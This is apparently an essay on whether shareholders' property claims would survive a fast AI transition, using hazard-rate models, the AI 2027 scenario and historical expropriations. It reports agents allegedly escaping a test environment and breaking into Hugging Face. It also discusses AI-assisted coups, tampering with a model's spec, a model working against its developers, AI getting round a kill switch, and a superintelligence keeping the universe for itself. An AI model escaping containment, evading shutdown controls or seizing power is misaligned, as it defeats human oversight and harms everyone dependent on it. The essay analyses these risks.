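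The complaint also describes an incident in which speed mattered more. On 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. An agent thinking a thousand times faster than a person would do about 83 days' worth of human thinking in that time.

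### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a speed-up far smaller than a thousandfold would overwhelm human decision-making. They imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Thirty former colonies become independent states with written constitutions within a year, and people first walk on the moon in 1929.

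If AI sped up technological progress, people would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological progress in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time.

They expect such a decade because AI could multiply the amount of research. In their model, a century of progress in ten years requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, which means nearly doubling every year. The model allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers getting in one another's way. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They add a tenfold allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

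Their argument requires technology to advance only about ten times faster than usual. For each of the three responses, the table shows how long the technological change that would happen during that response would have taken at the old pace.

| Response | Time it took | Change at 10 times the pace | Change at 1,000 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors | 4 days | 40 days | 11 years |
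| California's suit over the break-in | 130 days | 3.6 years | 356 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 5.3 years | 53 years | 5,300 years |

If technology advanced ten times faster, institutions could probably still apply a well-prepared rule, but lawmaking at its present speed would be too slow to produce a new one in time. It would be as if a law proposed in 1925 became enforceable in 1978, after the arrival of nuclear weapons, antibiotics and the personal computer.

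Congress can pass a law within a day in a crisis. On 9 March 1933, with banks closed across the United States, it received, debated and passed the Emergency Banking Act, and President Roosevelt signed it the same day. Most members had not read the bill. A decade with a crisis every few months would probably bring many laws passed this quickly, and Williamson's windows for reform would rarely be closed. The 1933 bill happened to work, but his warning that reformers often fail applies even more when they have only one day to act.

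Slow institutions might also slow the technology itself. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* reports that the economist Philippe Aghion fears governments, regulators and schools will adapt too slowly for Europe to get the full benefit of AI. Extrapolating from electricity and information technology, he estimated that AI could add about 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. Institutions have coped with changes of that size before. The disagreement depends on whether AI will be another tool for researchers or will replace them, and Aghion's extrapolation assumes the first.

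This kind of friction gives institutions time to respond when harm depends on people adopting a product. It gave nobody time in July, when the agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, before OpenAI had released the most capable model involved.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting early on treaties and new institutions, since even superintelligent advisers might not make negotiations much quicker. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that would mark the start of rapid change, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Rules tied to that trigger would already exist when officials needed them. But legislators can prepare in this way only for problems they foresee, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for the kind of model that dominated the field less than two years later.

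## Two opposite conclusions drawn from speed

Bjartur and Alexander both expect AI to move faster than human institutions, but they draw opposite conclusions about property. Bjartur thinks so much will happen in a short time that nobody should expect today's ownership claims to survive. Alexander thinks people may have too little time to replace existing arrangements, including money.

### Bjartur's argument

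Bjartur made his case on Twitter, largely as a series of rhetorical questions, and explained it further in the comments under Lermen's post. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. After advanced AI arrives, the agents who make history will think thousands of times faster than people do now.
2. The faster those agents think, the more history happens in each calendar year.
3. Property regimes, the rules that settle who owns what, fall from time to time in the course of history.
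4. So the present property regime should fall soon, as the calendar measures it.

A common objection is that institutions are surprisingly robust. Bjartur grants that they may be, but asks how long they have existed in their present form and how fast history will move. Company shares that have lasted 200 years did so at the old pace. At a thousand times that pace, they would have to survive another 200 years' worth of history in 73 days.

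Bjartur also accuses his opponents of choosing which parts of history will continue. He says they assume that the forces upholding property will still operate, but that the forces that occasionally dissolve it, such as coups, will not. Trammell and Patel do state this assumption. In a passage quoted in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, they write that the wars and other shocks that used to reset fortunes could disappear if AI makes the world more stable. Bjartur sees no reason to assume that it will.

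The argument is weakest where it infers fast historical change from fast thinking. A thousand years' worth of AI thought about pure mathematics would not topple a government. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Alexander himself, forecasts an extremely rapid transition, but even there the economy accelerates less than research. By February 2028, AI research is moving 200 times faster than it would without AI. Economic growth speeds up only about thirtyfold over a few years, because somebody still has to buy equipment, assemble machines and move them around.

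It also matters who makes the decisions. If fast AI systems only carry out people's wishes, new wishes still arrive at human speed.

### The argument in numbers

A simple model can illustrate how much depends on these points. Suppose a property regime falls on average once in every T years of history, and the danger is the same in each of those years. The hazard rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that something still standing will fall, is then 1/T. If history runs k times faster, each calendar year contains k years of history and the hazard rate rises to k/T. To find the chance that the regime lasts t calendar years, divide that time into many short intervals and multiply together the chances of surviving each one. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches

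P(t) = exp(−kt/T)

and the regime's expected life is T/k years. The table uses T = 200. That is only a round number, and how often upheavals have really reset property is a question for historians.

| Pace of history | Expected life of the regime | Chance of lasting 1 year | Chance of lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 years | 99.5% | 95% |
| 10 times faster | 20 years | 95% | 61% |
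| 40 times faster | 5 years | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 times faster | 73 days | 0.7% | Practically none |

These figures assume that every cause of collapse speeds up equally, which is hard to believe. Let f be the share of the ordinary hazard that runs on the fast clock, while the rest stays on the calendar. The expected life becomes

T / (1 − f + fk)

| Share of the hazard that speeds up | Expected life at 10 times the pace | Expected life at 1,000 times the pace |
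|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 200 years |
| 0.1% | 198 years | 100 years |
| 1% | 183 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 105 years | 2 years |
| All | 20 years | 73 days |

If one in a hundred of the dangers to a property regime speeds up a thousandfold, the regime's expected life falls from 200 years to about 18. If the speedup is only tenfold, a few fast dangers hardly matter. Under Amdahl's law, slow steps dominate because a project isn't finished until every step is. The reverse holds for a property regime, where the fastest cause dominates because a single cause is enough to end it.

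The dispute is therefore over which causes of collapse speed up. Bad harvests depend on the seasons, and people may take a generation to lose faith in an old order. A financial panic could run much faster where software does the trading. Wars would speed up unevenly, because hacking needs little more than computers but an invasion needs ships and fuel.

Coups are probably the most important case. Plotters have usually needed time to win over officers, and any officer they approached might betray them. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors point out that once an army of AI-controlled drones and robots is stronger than the human army, power depends on who controls the AI rather than on what soldiers are willing to fight for. Plotters with access to the right computers might then be able to seize power within hours.

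The forces that protect property could speed up as well. Suppose that at the ordinary pace someone makes a serious attempt to overturn the regime every 20 years, and one attempt in ten succeeds, so the regime lasts 200 years on average. At a thousand times the pace, there are 50 attempts a year. If one in ten still succeeds, the regime lasts 73 days on average. For it to last 200 years, its defenders would have to defeat all but one attempt in 10,000.

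Bjartur's complaint is strong here. If attackers and defenders both become a thousand times faster and neither side gains an advantage, property falls a thousand times sooner. His opponents need defence to improve far more than attack, or a reason why few people would attack at all.

The model leaves out one possibility that favours them. Somebody might soon bring about lock-in, which makes an arrangement practically impossible to change. The regime's chance of surviving until then depends on how much history happens first. If the transition contains 20 years' worth of history, the regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving it, whether it takes 20 years or a week. But Bjartur compares the transition to the appearance of a new species, so he would presumably think that 20 ordinary years grossly understates the danger. Whoever achieves lock-in might also lock in new rules of ownership.

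### Alexander's argument from lack of time

In his reply to Lermen, Alexander assumed that AI would follow its developer's written specification, or "spec", as companies already train it to do. He does not expect much time between AI that works like a good remote worker and superintelligence, so developers would have little opportunity to switch to another approach to alignment. The first superintelligence would therefore still answer to a corporate board, which Alexander expects to gain government members once officials recognise the national security stakes.

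Policymakers would then ask the superintelligence how to get through the transition safely, and it would give them very good advice. Government and economic life would develop from their earlier forms, and money could keep its value, partly because nobody would have time to change the system. Alexander adds that a communist revolution would be hard during the transition for all the usual reasons.

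Bjartur counts time as the AIs experience it, which gives them plenty of time to change everything, while Alexander counts the weeks or months in which people would have to agree on something new. Both could be right about the amount of time, but they disagree about who would have to make the change.

If abolishing shares requires a legislature, lack of time protects shareholders, at least for a while. The EU needed more than five years to propose, pass and begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. But lack of time is a poor defence against a coup, which happens quickly and succeeds partly because other people cannot react soon enough.

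Alexander separately argues that a chief executive would find it difficult to stage a coup by redirecting a company's AI to personal ends. Alexander compares the plan to a hospital chief executive trying to get the staff to poison the 1 per cent of patients he dislikes. The AI executive would have to replace the alignment team with people who were loyal and extremely competent, since a mistake could destroy the world. The new team would then have to spend months altering every important model without a colleague asking questions or alerting the government. The company would also need such a large lead that no rival or foreign country could respond. An executive who moved early would have to keep the conspiracy together for years, but one who waited might find the government watching closely.

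Other commenters found gaps in this. One suggested that a plot could consist of steps that each look harmless. For example, the AI might have orders to follow the latest published version of the spec, and an executive with the right passwords could replace that document at the last moment. Another asked whether the whole company might use the AI for its own advantage, leaving no loyal colleagues to object. A third noted that OpenAI's specification tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, so an AI that refused to help steal a company might not stop another AI from stealing it.

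These objections weaken Alexander's case, but he was defending a possibility, not predicting it. The hospital comparison is strongest while many people still have to cooperate. He concedes that a plotter could wait until AIs do most of the alignment work, though he thinks this requires implausible assumptions about who has which permissions.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

Alexander referred Lermen to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for a fuller version of his view. *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, presents this one as a forecast of how people might keep control, not as a recommendation.

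In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that the most advanced model at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, may be working against its developers. The White House expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of executives and officials, which votes 6–4 to slow down. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders accept this in return for concessions, including places in the project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

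The committee grows to between ten and twenty technology executives and government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the spec. The spec prohibits AIs from helping with unapproved attempts to alter the goals of future AIs. All members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the models, which makes it difficult to use a superintelligent adviser to plot against colleagues.

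This puts Alexander's carry-over of existing rules into practice, but Congress loses much of its importance. During the 2028 election campaign, an opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow, and the public mostly accepts this. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note to an earlier part of the story that neither Congress nor the courts stop the project because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed.

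Shareholders do very well for a time, as the stock market soars in 2029 and people with the right AI investments become billionaires or trillionaires. But even the richest have less power than the tiny group that controls the AIs. Shareholders keep their cash-flow rights, which entitle them to part of a company's profits, but the control right, the power to decide what the company does, has moved to the committee. Almost all government revenue comes from taxing the AI companies, or perhaps from nationalising them.

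One commenter objected that such a committee would become a new ruling class and displace the shareholders, as barbarian lords replaced Roman patricians and industrial capitalists replaced the landed gentry. The commenter added that newly powerful elites often overthrow old ones during technological transitions. Alexander replied that no executive could seize control without help from part of the existing system, and that some committee members might be among the company's biggest shareholders. He argued that once enough of that system is involved, those involved might keep money for the same reasons people keep it now.

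His answer explains why committee members might want money to go on existing. It is less reassuring for small shareholders, because the committee could protect its own members' holdings and cancel everyone else's. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also consider the arrangement unstable. They expect the committee eventually to hand its power to democratic institutions or use the AIs to end democracy, perhaps after purging some of its own members. They think the decisive struggle would probably take place as early as 2028, because the AIs could foresee it.

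The scenario is also a limited test of Bjartur's argument, because AIs running thousands of times faster than people appear only around 2030, at the end of the story. When superintelligence arrives in April 2028, nearly half a million AI researchers work at 40 times human speed. In the simple model, a property regime has a 67 per cent chance of surviving two years at 40 times the ordinary pace, even if every danger speeds up. Alexander and Bjartur could therefore both accept most of the plot and still disagree about the 2030s.

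### Whether conspirators would honour shares

Even if a few people seized control of superintelligence, they might choose to divide the gains by shareholding. A LessWrong commenter called williawa defended this possibility against Bjartur. In williawa's story, a company works out how to align AI, and the people who set its goals, perhaps the board, tell it to do what they say. The AI sabotages rivals, keeps governments from interfering and soon gives the group control of the world. The members cannot agree on what to do with it, so they divide the universe among themselves, agree on a few rules, such as a ban on simulated torture, and build the next generation of AIs to enforce the borders.

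According to williawa, the AI's thinking speed makes no difference here. The people in the group decide what they want and the AI obeys, so the agents who make history still think at human speed. This answers Bjartur's first premise well if the AI's obedience is secure. Bjartur had argued on Twitter that the human owners would be the weak point, because people are easy to deceive and an owner with a whole galaxy would give others an enormous incentive to manipulate them. He ridiculed the idea that a personal "AI nanny" would solve this. In williawa's version, the guardian AIs come first and prevent such attacks, so the remaining disagreement is over whether anyone could build guardians that good.

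Lermen raised a different problem, which is that if several people can command a superintelligence, one of them might quickly use it to get rid of the others. He thought the inner circle would therefore have to be very small or just one person. But williawa thought the rules in the next generation of AIs would prevent this too.

Existing shares matter only when the group decides how large each slice should be. A board that felt accountable to its shareholders could use the share register, which williawa thought might serve as a fair Schelling point (in game theory, an option people settle on because each expects the others to choose it).

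Bjartur thought that conspirators willing to betray humanity would also be willing to betray stockholders, and would more naturally split the universe equally among themselves. He also expected technical staff, not the board, to carry out the plot. If ten engineers who together owned 1 per cent of the company seized control, dividing the universe by shareholding would give 99 per cent of it to people who had taken no part, which Bjartur called "a strange sort of altruism".

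Bjartur has the better of this part of the argument. A share register is ready-made and easy to check, which might help if the conspirators were the largest shareholders, but otherwise they would have to reward outsiders at their own expense. Still, williawa was claiming very little. Williawa gave a probability of over 90 per cent to outcomes in which the superintelligence would not care about property rights at all, and within the remainder thought a split among the inner circle likelier than one among stockholders. Both agreed that existing property law would not survive. Bjartur still objected that slices of the universe under obedient AIs differ from shares that governments tax and courts protect.

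### Property law from 2025

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reached a similar conclusion in January 2026 without relying on speed. In his reply to Trammell and Patel, he found it odd to assume that AI could do everything people do while humans still controlled it under property law as understood in 2025. He thought it more realistic that humans would lose control. If AI instead brought abundance, he expected ideas about property rights to change considerably.

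People care who owns a thing partly because it is scarce. If robots could build anyone a good house in a week, people might defend their title to a particular house less fiercely. Some things would still be scarce, though. In *AI 2027*, for example, Manhattan penthouses become harder than ever for ordinary people to afford.

In the model, Bjartur's argument raises k and Thompson's lowers T. If abundance or the loss of human control made property regimes so fragile that they lasted only 20 years on average at the ordinary pace, they would last as long as today's regime would at ten times that pace. People's ideas about property could shift without anyone planning it, so Alexander's point that nobody has time to change the rules does not rebut Thompson's argument.

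Thompson and Bjartur both doubt that people should be designing taxes now for the world Trammell and Patel describe. Thompson is less worried, partly because people have adapted before. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to 1 per cent 200 years later, and people found other work. But at ten times the pace, they would have had 20 years to do it, less than half a working life.

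### Institutions that adapt and institutions that do not

Existing ownership claims could fail whether or not institutions adapt to fast AI. If institutions do not adapt, courts, parliaments and share registers may continue as before while AI systems, or the people who control them, settle the important questions elsewhere. *AI 2027* describes an American and a Chinese superintelligence negotiating over the resources of space in July 2028. They divide the resources according to each side's power and agree to design another AI to enforce the deal. The deal creates property rights of a kind, but these do not derive from anybody's shares. If democratic control does not last, Mowshowitz expects the future to depend on whoever has taken power in practice, and he thinks this would by default be the AIs.

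Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, discuss a way for people to depend less on institutions. The state could give every citizen some valuable equipment, with a device for redirecting it, shutting it down or destroying it. They offer this "kill switch" as an extreme case and warn of immense risks if governments implemented it badly. The switch would give people without jobs something like the power to strike, but its owner would still react at human speed. While the owner sleeps for eight hours, an AI running a thousand times faster does eleven months of thinking, which is probably enough to find a way round the switch.

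If institutions do adapt, a state that can make new rules for AI in a day can also rewrite the rules of ownership in a day. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander suggested that such a change might be as small as the White House politely asking AI companies to change one instruction, so that in cases of conflict their AI obeys the US government instead of the parent company. He thought the government could easily get this at the time, and that it might have "cosmic ramifications" later. The change would give the government authority over fast AI without a new law, and shareholders would lose much of their say over what the AI does, even though they would keep their shares.

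An institution could try to avoid both dangers by enforcing rules faster without making them easier to change. AI judges could apply company law within seconds, while any amendment still required a large majority and a year's delay. This works for disputes that existing rules cover. But legislators would still need a faster way to deal with new problems, and they could use it to reduce the value of shares through taxes, licences or instructions to the AI. To prevent this, legislators would have to say in advance which measures count as interference with property and which as ordinary regulation.

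Institutions could also adapt without being hostile to existing owners. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centres and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The delay gives governments time to create new institutions, including a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) argues that wealth from before advanced AI still counts in the epilogue, because people may sell their claims on space and the rich can buy them. The critique compares this to Russia after communism, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It argues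 that a ban on selling the claims would prevent the same result.

Alexander wrote part of *AI 2040* and supports its plan. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026) he is gloomier about a fast transition than he was in his reply to Lermen. He writes that an uncontrolled transition could take only a year or two, that even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding, and that the likely outcome would be oligarchy or extinction. His earlier argument assumed that AI would follow its spec, so the two are consistent. But a ten-year delay would give people time to change the system, which would remove one of his reasons for thinking that money could survive.

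## What happened to property claims in past upheavals

Bjartur's argument depends on how often property regimes fall, and the figure of once in 200 years was only an illustration. Governments have rarely left all of a country's shareholders with nothing. More often they have cancelled one kind of property, or compensated some owners and not others.

### Total losses in Russia and China

The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in November 1917. About nine weeks later, on 11 January 1918 (still December 1917 in the Russian calendar), Sovnarkom's *Decree on Discontinuance of Interest and Dividend Payments* (1917) suspended dividends until the new government had decided how to nationalise industry. It also banned all dealings in bonds. The state took over large-scale industry only in June 1918, according to Harrison and Markevich (2012) in *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922*, so for five months shareholders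 could still own part of a factory on paper but receive no income from it.

In February 1918 the Bolsheviks cancelled the debts of earlier Russian governments. The Central Executive Committee's *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918) gave foreign lenders nothing. It let Russians of small means exchange up to 10,000 roubles of old bonds for a new Soviet loan, and it left deposits in state savings banks in place. The new loan and the deposits were soon worth very little, because prices rose nearly 8,000-fold between November 1917 and July 1921.

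The Bolsheviks repudiated the Russian state's debt of 60 billion roubles, about a quarter of which was held by foreigners. In 1919, 1.6 million people in France declared that they owned Russian bonds, according to Toussaint's *Russian loans never die* (2017). Oosterlinck's *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* examines why the bonds kept much of their price in Paris after the repudiation. Investors could imagine several rescues, each unlikely on its own: the Bolsheviks might lose the civil war or change their minds, France might compensate its citizens, or new states might take on part of the debt. The bonds traded until the 1990s, though the Soviet Union made only a token repayment, in 1987. If AI shares still had a price after a similar upheaval, that would be weak evidence that anyone would honour them.

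The Russian economy collapsed at the same time. Output per head had fallen by a fifth between 1913 and 1917, and it halved in the next two years. By 1919 large-scale industry produced 17 per cent of its 1913 output. In these years, under a system historians call "war communism", the state seized factories, requisitioned grain and tried to run production by decree.

Harrison and Markevich think that confiscation and rule by decree, rather than the civil war, were probably the first cause of the collapse, though they say the subject still lacks a definitive study. Output fell fastest before the heaviest fighting, and the decline was concentrated in industries that the state nationalised early. Between 1917 and 1919 peasants sowed a fifth less land in provinces with fighting, but they also sowed 12 per cent less in provinces without any.

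The Bolsheviks gained little from what they took. They had wrongly expected the banks to hold large private assets they could spend at once. Much of the confiscated land went to peasant communities instead of the state. Peasants who got almost nothing for their grain had no reason to grow more than they needed. In March 1921, facing famine and revolts, the government began to allow private trade again. Guive Assadi, interviewed on AXRP, cites this collapse in arguing that AIs would have reason to leave human property alone.

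The Shanghai stock exchange closed when Japanese troops arrived in December 1941, reopened in 1946 and closed again in 1949, the year the Communists took the city. The present exchange opened in December 1990. *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse* (Białkowski and Ronn, 2014) treats local and foreign shareholders as having lost everything in both the Russian and the Chinese revolutions.

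That is roughly right for people who held traded shares, but some Chinese owners did better. The new government took landlords' fields without payment, often violently, but treated many factory owners more gently at first. In 1956 it turned their firms into joint ventures with the state and paid them 5 per cent a year on an official valuation until the Cultural Revolution in 1966. In 1979, thirty years late, China also agreed to pay $80.5 million towards American claims of about $197 million, or some 41 cents on the dollar.

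### How often whole markets fail

Most estimates of long-run share returns come from the United States, where no revolution has interrupted trading. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) uses inflation-adjusted share-price indexes for 39 countries going back to the 1920s, including markets that closed for years or never reopened. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year in real terms, the most of any country. The median for the others was 0.8 per cent. These figures leave out dividends. Over 75 years, $100 would grow to about $2,350 at the American rate and $182 at the median rate.

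Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that survived. Investors who study only American shares make it, because nobody in 1921 could be sure which country would have the best century. The bias also affects worldwide averages. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) summarises an earlier version of the study, in which an index that counted each market only since its last interruption rose by 5.35 per cent a year. When Jorion and Goetzmann added the failed markets and assumed that each had lost half its value, the figure fell to 4.74 per cent. After 75 years, the index of survivors would be about 50 per cent higher than the one that included failed markets.

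For the published version, Jorion and Goetzmann assumed a loss of 75 per cent when a market disappeared for good. Białkowski and Ronn think it should be 100 per cent. They also object to how Jorion and Goetzmann treated markets that reopened, such as Germany's, by joining the prices from before and after the closure and spreading the fall evenly over the gap. Białkowski and Ronn would record a total loss in 1933, when the Nazis ended civil rights, because property means little to someone the state can strip of every right.

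A total loss seems too high for the many German shareholders who still had their shares after the war. But the objection does reveal a weakness in the data, because a stock index can recover even if some of the original shareholders never do. The Nazis robbed Jewish shareholders while the companies carried on under other owners. AI companies could likewise prosper after a transition in which their present shareholders lost everything.

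Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton have built a longer record, which starts in 1900 with 23 countries that then had 98 per cent of the world's stock market value. They write in *Financial Market History* (CFA Institute Research Foundation, 2016) that all of these markets closed at some point, usually in wartime. In 21 of them, investors' returns can be traced across the closure. Expropriation followed only in China and in Russia, which had 5 or 6 per cent of the world's market value in 1900.

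Investment Officer's report on the 2026 edition of their work adds a second Russian wipeout, in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions and Russian restrictions stopped foreign investors from selling their shares, and index providers valued those shares at practically nothing, although Russians still owned theirs.

Markets in 23 countries suffered three total losses over 126 years, or about one per thousand years of a market's existence. In the hazard-rate model, a property regime that fell once in 1,000 years would last a year on average if history ran a thousand times faster.

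The true rate could easily be several times higher, because the estimate rests on only three events and the 23 countries leave out most of Eastern Europe. Communist governments there also took investors' assets without compensation, according to Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Financial Markets*. The count also excludes claims that lost nearly all their value without expropriation, such as German bonds in the hyperinflation of 1922 and 1923.

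### Who received compensation

The abolition of slavery ended some of the largest property claims of the nineteenth century. Nobody should have held these claims, but courts enforced them and banks lent against them, as they did with land. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to free about 800,000 people in the colonies and pay their owners £20 million, around 40 per cent of a year's government spending. This was less than half of what officials thought the enslaved people would have sold for. The owners also received several more years of mostly unpaid labour, which the law called "apprenticeship", while the people they had enslaved received no compensation.

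In 1860, slaveholders in the United States claimed about four million people as property, whose market value made up close to half of all wealth in the South. When Congress abolished slavery in Washington, D.C., in 1862, it paid loyal owners up to $300 for each person freed. But the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery nationwide in 1865 without paying owners, and in 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment barred the states and the federal government from compensating them.

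British slave owners had allies and seats in the Parliament that decided their compensation, while Southern slave owners had just lost a war. Their legal claims were similar, so bargaining power at abolition probably explains most of the difference in compensation.

The government that took power in Japan in 1868 inherited the duty to pay hereditary stipends to the samurai, the old warrior class. The stipends took up perhaps a third of its revenue, and in 1876 it made the samurai exchange them for government bonds. Some 500 of the greatest lords received about 60,000 yen each in bonds, at 5 per cent interest. Around 260,000 ordinary samurai received an average of about 415 yen in bonds, at 7 per cent. This paid them about 29 yen a year, less than a labourer earned. Inflation soon reduced the value of that income, and many samurai sold their bonds. Some of the lords put theirs into a new bank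 and remained rich.

French nobles lost their feudal dues, payments peasants owed them by inherited right. In 1789 the revolutionaries planned to make peasants buy their way out of many of these dues, but in 1793 they cancelled the rest without compensating the nobles. The state confiscated and sold the estates of nobles who fled abroad, while most of those who stayed kept much of their land. In 1825, after the monarchy had returned, the government granted the émigrés and their heirs nearly a billion francs in bonds. People who had lent to the French state did worse than many landowners, because in 1797 it effectively wrote off two-thirds of its debt.

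Owners of AI shares might therefore receive something even if a government abolished their shares. But compensation is usually a new claim on the same government, so its value would depend on that government instead of the company. The government could later cut the claim or let inflation destroy its value.

### Families that recovered after losing their property

Some families have regained their position without getting their property back. The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti studied how long family advantages can last by matching surnames in a 1427 tax census of Florence with tax records from 2011. Taxpayers whose surnames had been at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 per cent more in 2011 than those whose surnames had been at the 10th percentile. The gap in wealth was over 10 per cent.

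Almost all of the original advantage had disappeared after six centuries, but ordinary estimates of social mobility imply that nothing measurable should have remained. Surnames are an imperfect guide to descent because unrelated families can share one. The study also provides little evidence about expropriation because, as The National Interest's *China Has Completely Failed To Defeat Income Inequality* points out, Italians never went through a communist revolution.

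China's revolutions largely removed the pre-revolutionary elite's economic advantage in the short run, but the elite's grandchildren later earned about 16 per cent more than other people and had about 11 per cent more years of schooling. *Persistence through Revolutions*, by Alberto Alesina and four co-authors, documents this using archival records, censuses and household surveys. It also finds signs that parents had passed on knowledge, skills and attitudes, and that ties between relatives had survived.

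Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson studied white families in the American South by linking people across censuses. They compared households that had been equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. The households with more slaves were much poorer by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Marriage and connections to other elite families seem to have helped, while inherited skills seem to have mattered less than in China.

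Southern slaveholders were better placed to recover than Chinese landlords. Many kept their land, and white Southerners soon regained control of state governments and used it to keep black workers poor and without votes. The study therefore shows people recovering from the loss of one very large asset in a society that still favoured them.

None of these families recovered because somebody honoured an old claim. A Chinese landlord's granddaughter who became an engineer did not get his fields back. The studies therefore show that families can recover after losing their claims, but this does not help somebody who hopes to live off those claims.

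Full automation would make the ways these families recovered less effective. Knowing how to run a business would earn little if AI ran businesses better, and an education would no longer lead to a well-paid job. Connections might keep their value longer, especially if a few people still controlled the AI and did favours for friends and relatives. Marriage can help after a partial expropriation, but it is nearly useless after a complete one because no other family has wealth to share. Recovery in China and the South also took two generations. If AI thought a thousand times faster than people, it would do 30,000 years' worth of thinking in thirty years, and the opportunities the grandchildren were hoping for would probably be gone by then.

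### Whether industrialisation cancelled old claims

These cases mix economic change with war and revolution. In countries that industrialised without a revolution, most large owners kept their legal claims, though some of those claims lost much of their value. British canal companies lost traffic to the railways and paid smaller dividends. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe, and rents on English farmland fell by roughly a quarter in twenty years.

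An old industry can be a good investment while it declines. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) calculate in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that about 80 per cent of the value of the American market in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct. Railways alone fell from 63 per cent of the market to below 1 per cent, yet railway shares have outperformed the market since 1900. The railways' weight in the market fell largely because new industries issued shares, which can happen without railway investors losing money.

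Starting in 1900 makes the railways look better because it leaves out the depression of the 1890s, when companies that ran about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Courts often gave control to the creditors, and many shareholders lost most of their money even though the law worked as intended.

People with weaker claims fared worse during industrialisation. Between about 1750 and 1850, Parliament passed some 4,000 enclosure acts, which turned open fields and common land into private farms. Villagers who had grazed a cow or gathered firewood by custom often lost that right, and many received little or no compensation because they had no written proof of it. Large landowners, who were well represented in Parliament, generally gained. Even in a peaceful transition, whether a claim survived could depend on its holder's influence over the people rewriting the rules.

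War and revolution are also hard to separate from technology. Harrison and Markevich describe how Russia's factories switched to making weapons and uniforms during the First World War. Peasants could no longer buy the goods they wanted, so they sold less food, and shortages in the cities set off the revolution of February 1917. Industrial warfare helped bring down the government that would have protected Russian shares, although it did not itself cancel any. Japan's new rulers ended the samurai stipends partly because they needed money to catch up with countries that had steamships and modern guns.

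So industrialisation by itself is weak evidence that new technology makes old shares legally void. It is better evidence that technology can upset the balance of power and that the winners then decide which claims to honour.

### How an AI shareholder's position differs

In every case so far, whoever took property needed many other people to keep working, which gave even the Bolsheviks a reason to retreat from confiscation in 1921. Under full automation, a government could confiscate everything without losing output when farmers or factory workers slow down, so past expropriations may overstate what it would lose. The new owners were also always human, so studying more countries or earlier periods would not show what happens when AI systems become the owners.

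A shareholder in OpenAI or Anthropic cannot occupy a data centre, and would depend on a company, a register and a court to uphold the claim. Owners of Russian factory shares were in much the same position in January 1918, when the Bolsheviks stopped their income with a three-sentence decree. A French noble who stayed on his estate was harder to dispossess, because the revolutionaries had to physically remove him.

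## Whether more powerful AI systems would respect human property

A property claim survives as long as everyone strong enough to take the property leaves it alone. They might do so because the owner, or a state protecting the owner, could defeat or punish them. They might gain more from trading with the owner than from stealing. They might respect property out of habit, without weighing the consequences each time. Or they might own property themselves and not want to damage the system that protects it.

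If AI systems become far more powerful than people, human force will not deter them, and under full automation they will not need human labour. A habit of respecting property could outlast both restraints, since AI systems learn from human writing, but people have not always had this habit. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, points to hunter-gatherers, who made successful hunters share their kills and sometimes murdered those who refused. He concludes that people respect property because it helps them coordinate, not out of instinct. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether AI systems would find human property worth protecting.

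### The case that human claims would lapse

In *On Owning Galaxies*, Lermen argues that property depends on power. His example is the Aztecs, who were rich but militarily weak and lost their gold to the Spanish. He expects a superintelligence to treat human wealth the same way. He asks readers to imagine being a superintelligence that can either keep the universe for its own purposes or hand it to humans, do whatever they ask and perhaps let them replace it one day. He thinks it would easily choose to keep the universe.

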